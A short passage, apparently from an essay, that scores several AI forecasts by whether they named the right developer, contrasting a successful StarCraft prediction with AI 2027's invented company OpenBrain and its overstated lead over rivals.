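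Greenblatt and nostalgebraist each predicted how good a named model would be, but neither predicted that it would do something before its rivals. McLau came closer. An OpenAI model did solve a Millennium problem, but about nine months after his deadline, and it was a model from a later generation. The StarCraft prediction is the only clear success. It named the developer and the game, and DeepMind's AlphaStar later beat a top professional 5–0.

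AI 2027 used an invented company, OpenBrain, instead of predicting which real company would lead. It predicted that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors at the end of 2025. Its forecasters later judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. With a gap that small, a forecaster could understand the technology very well and still name the wrong company.
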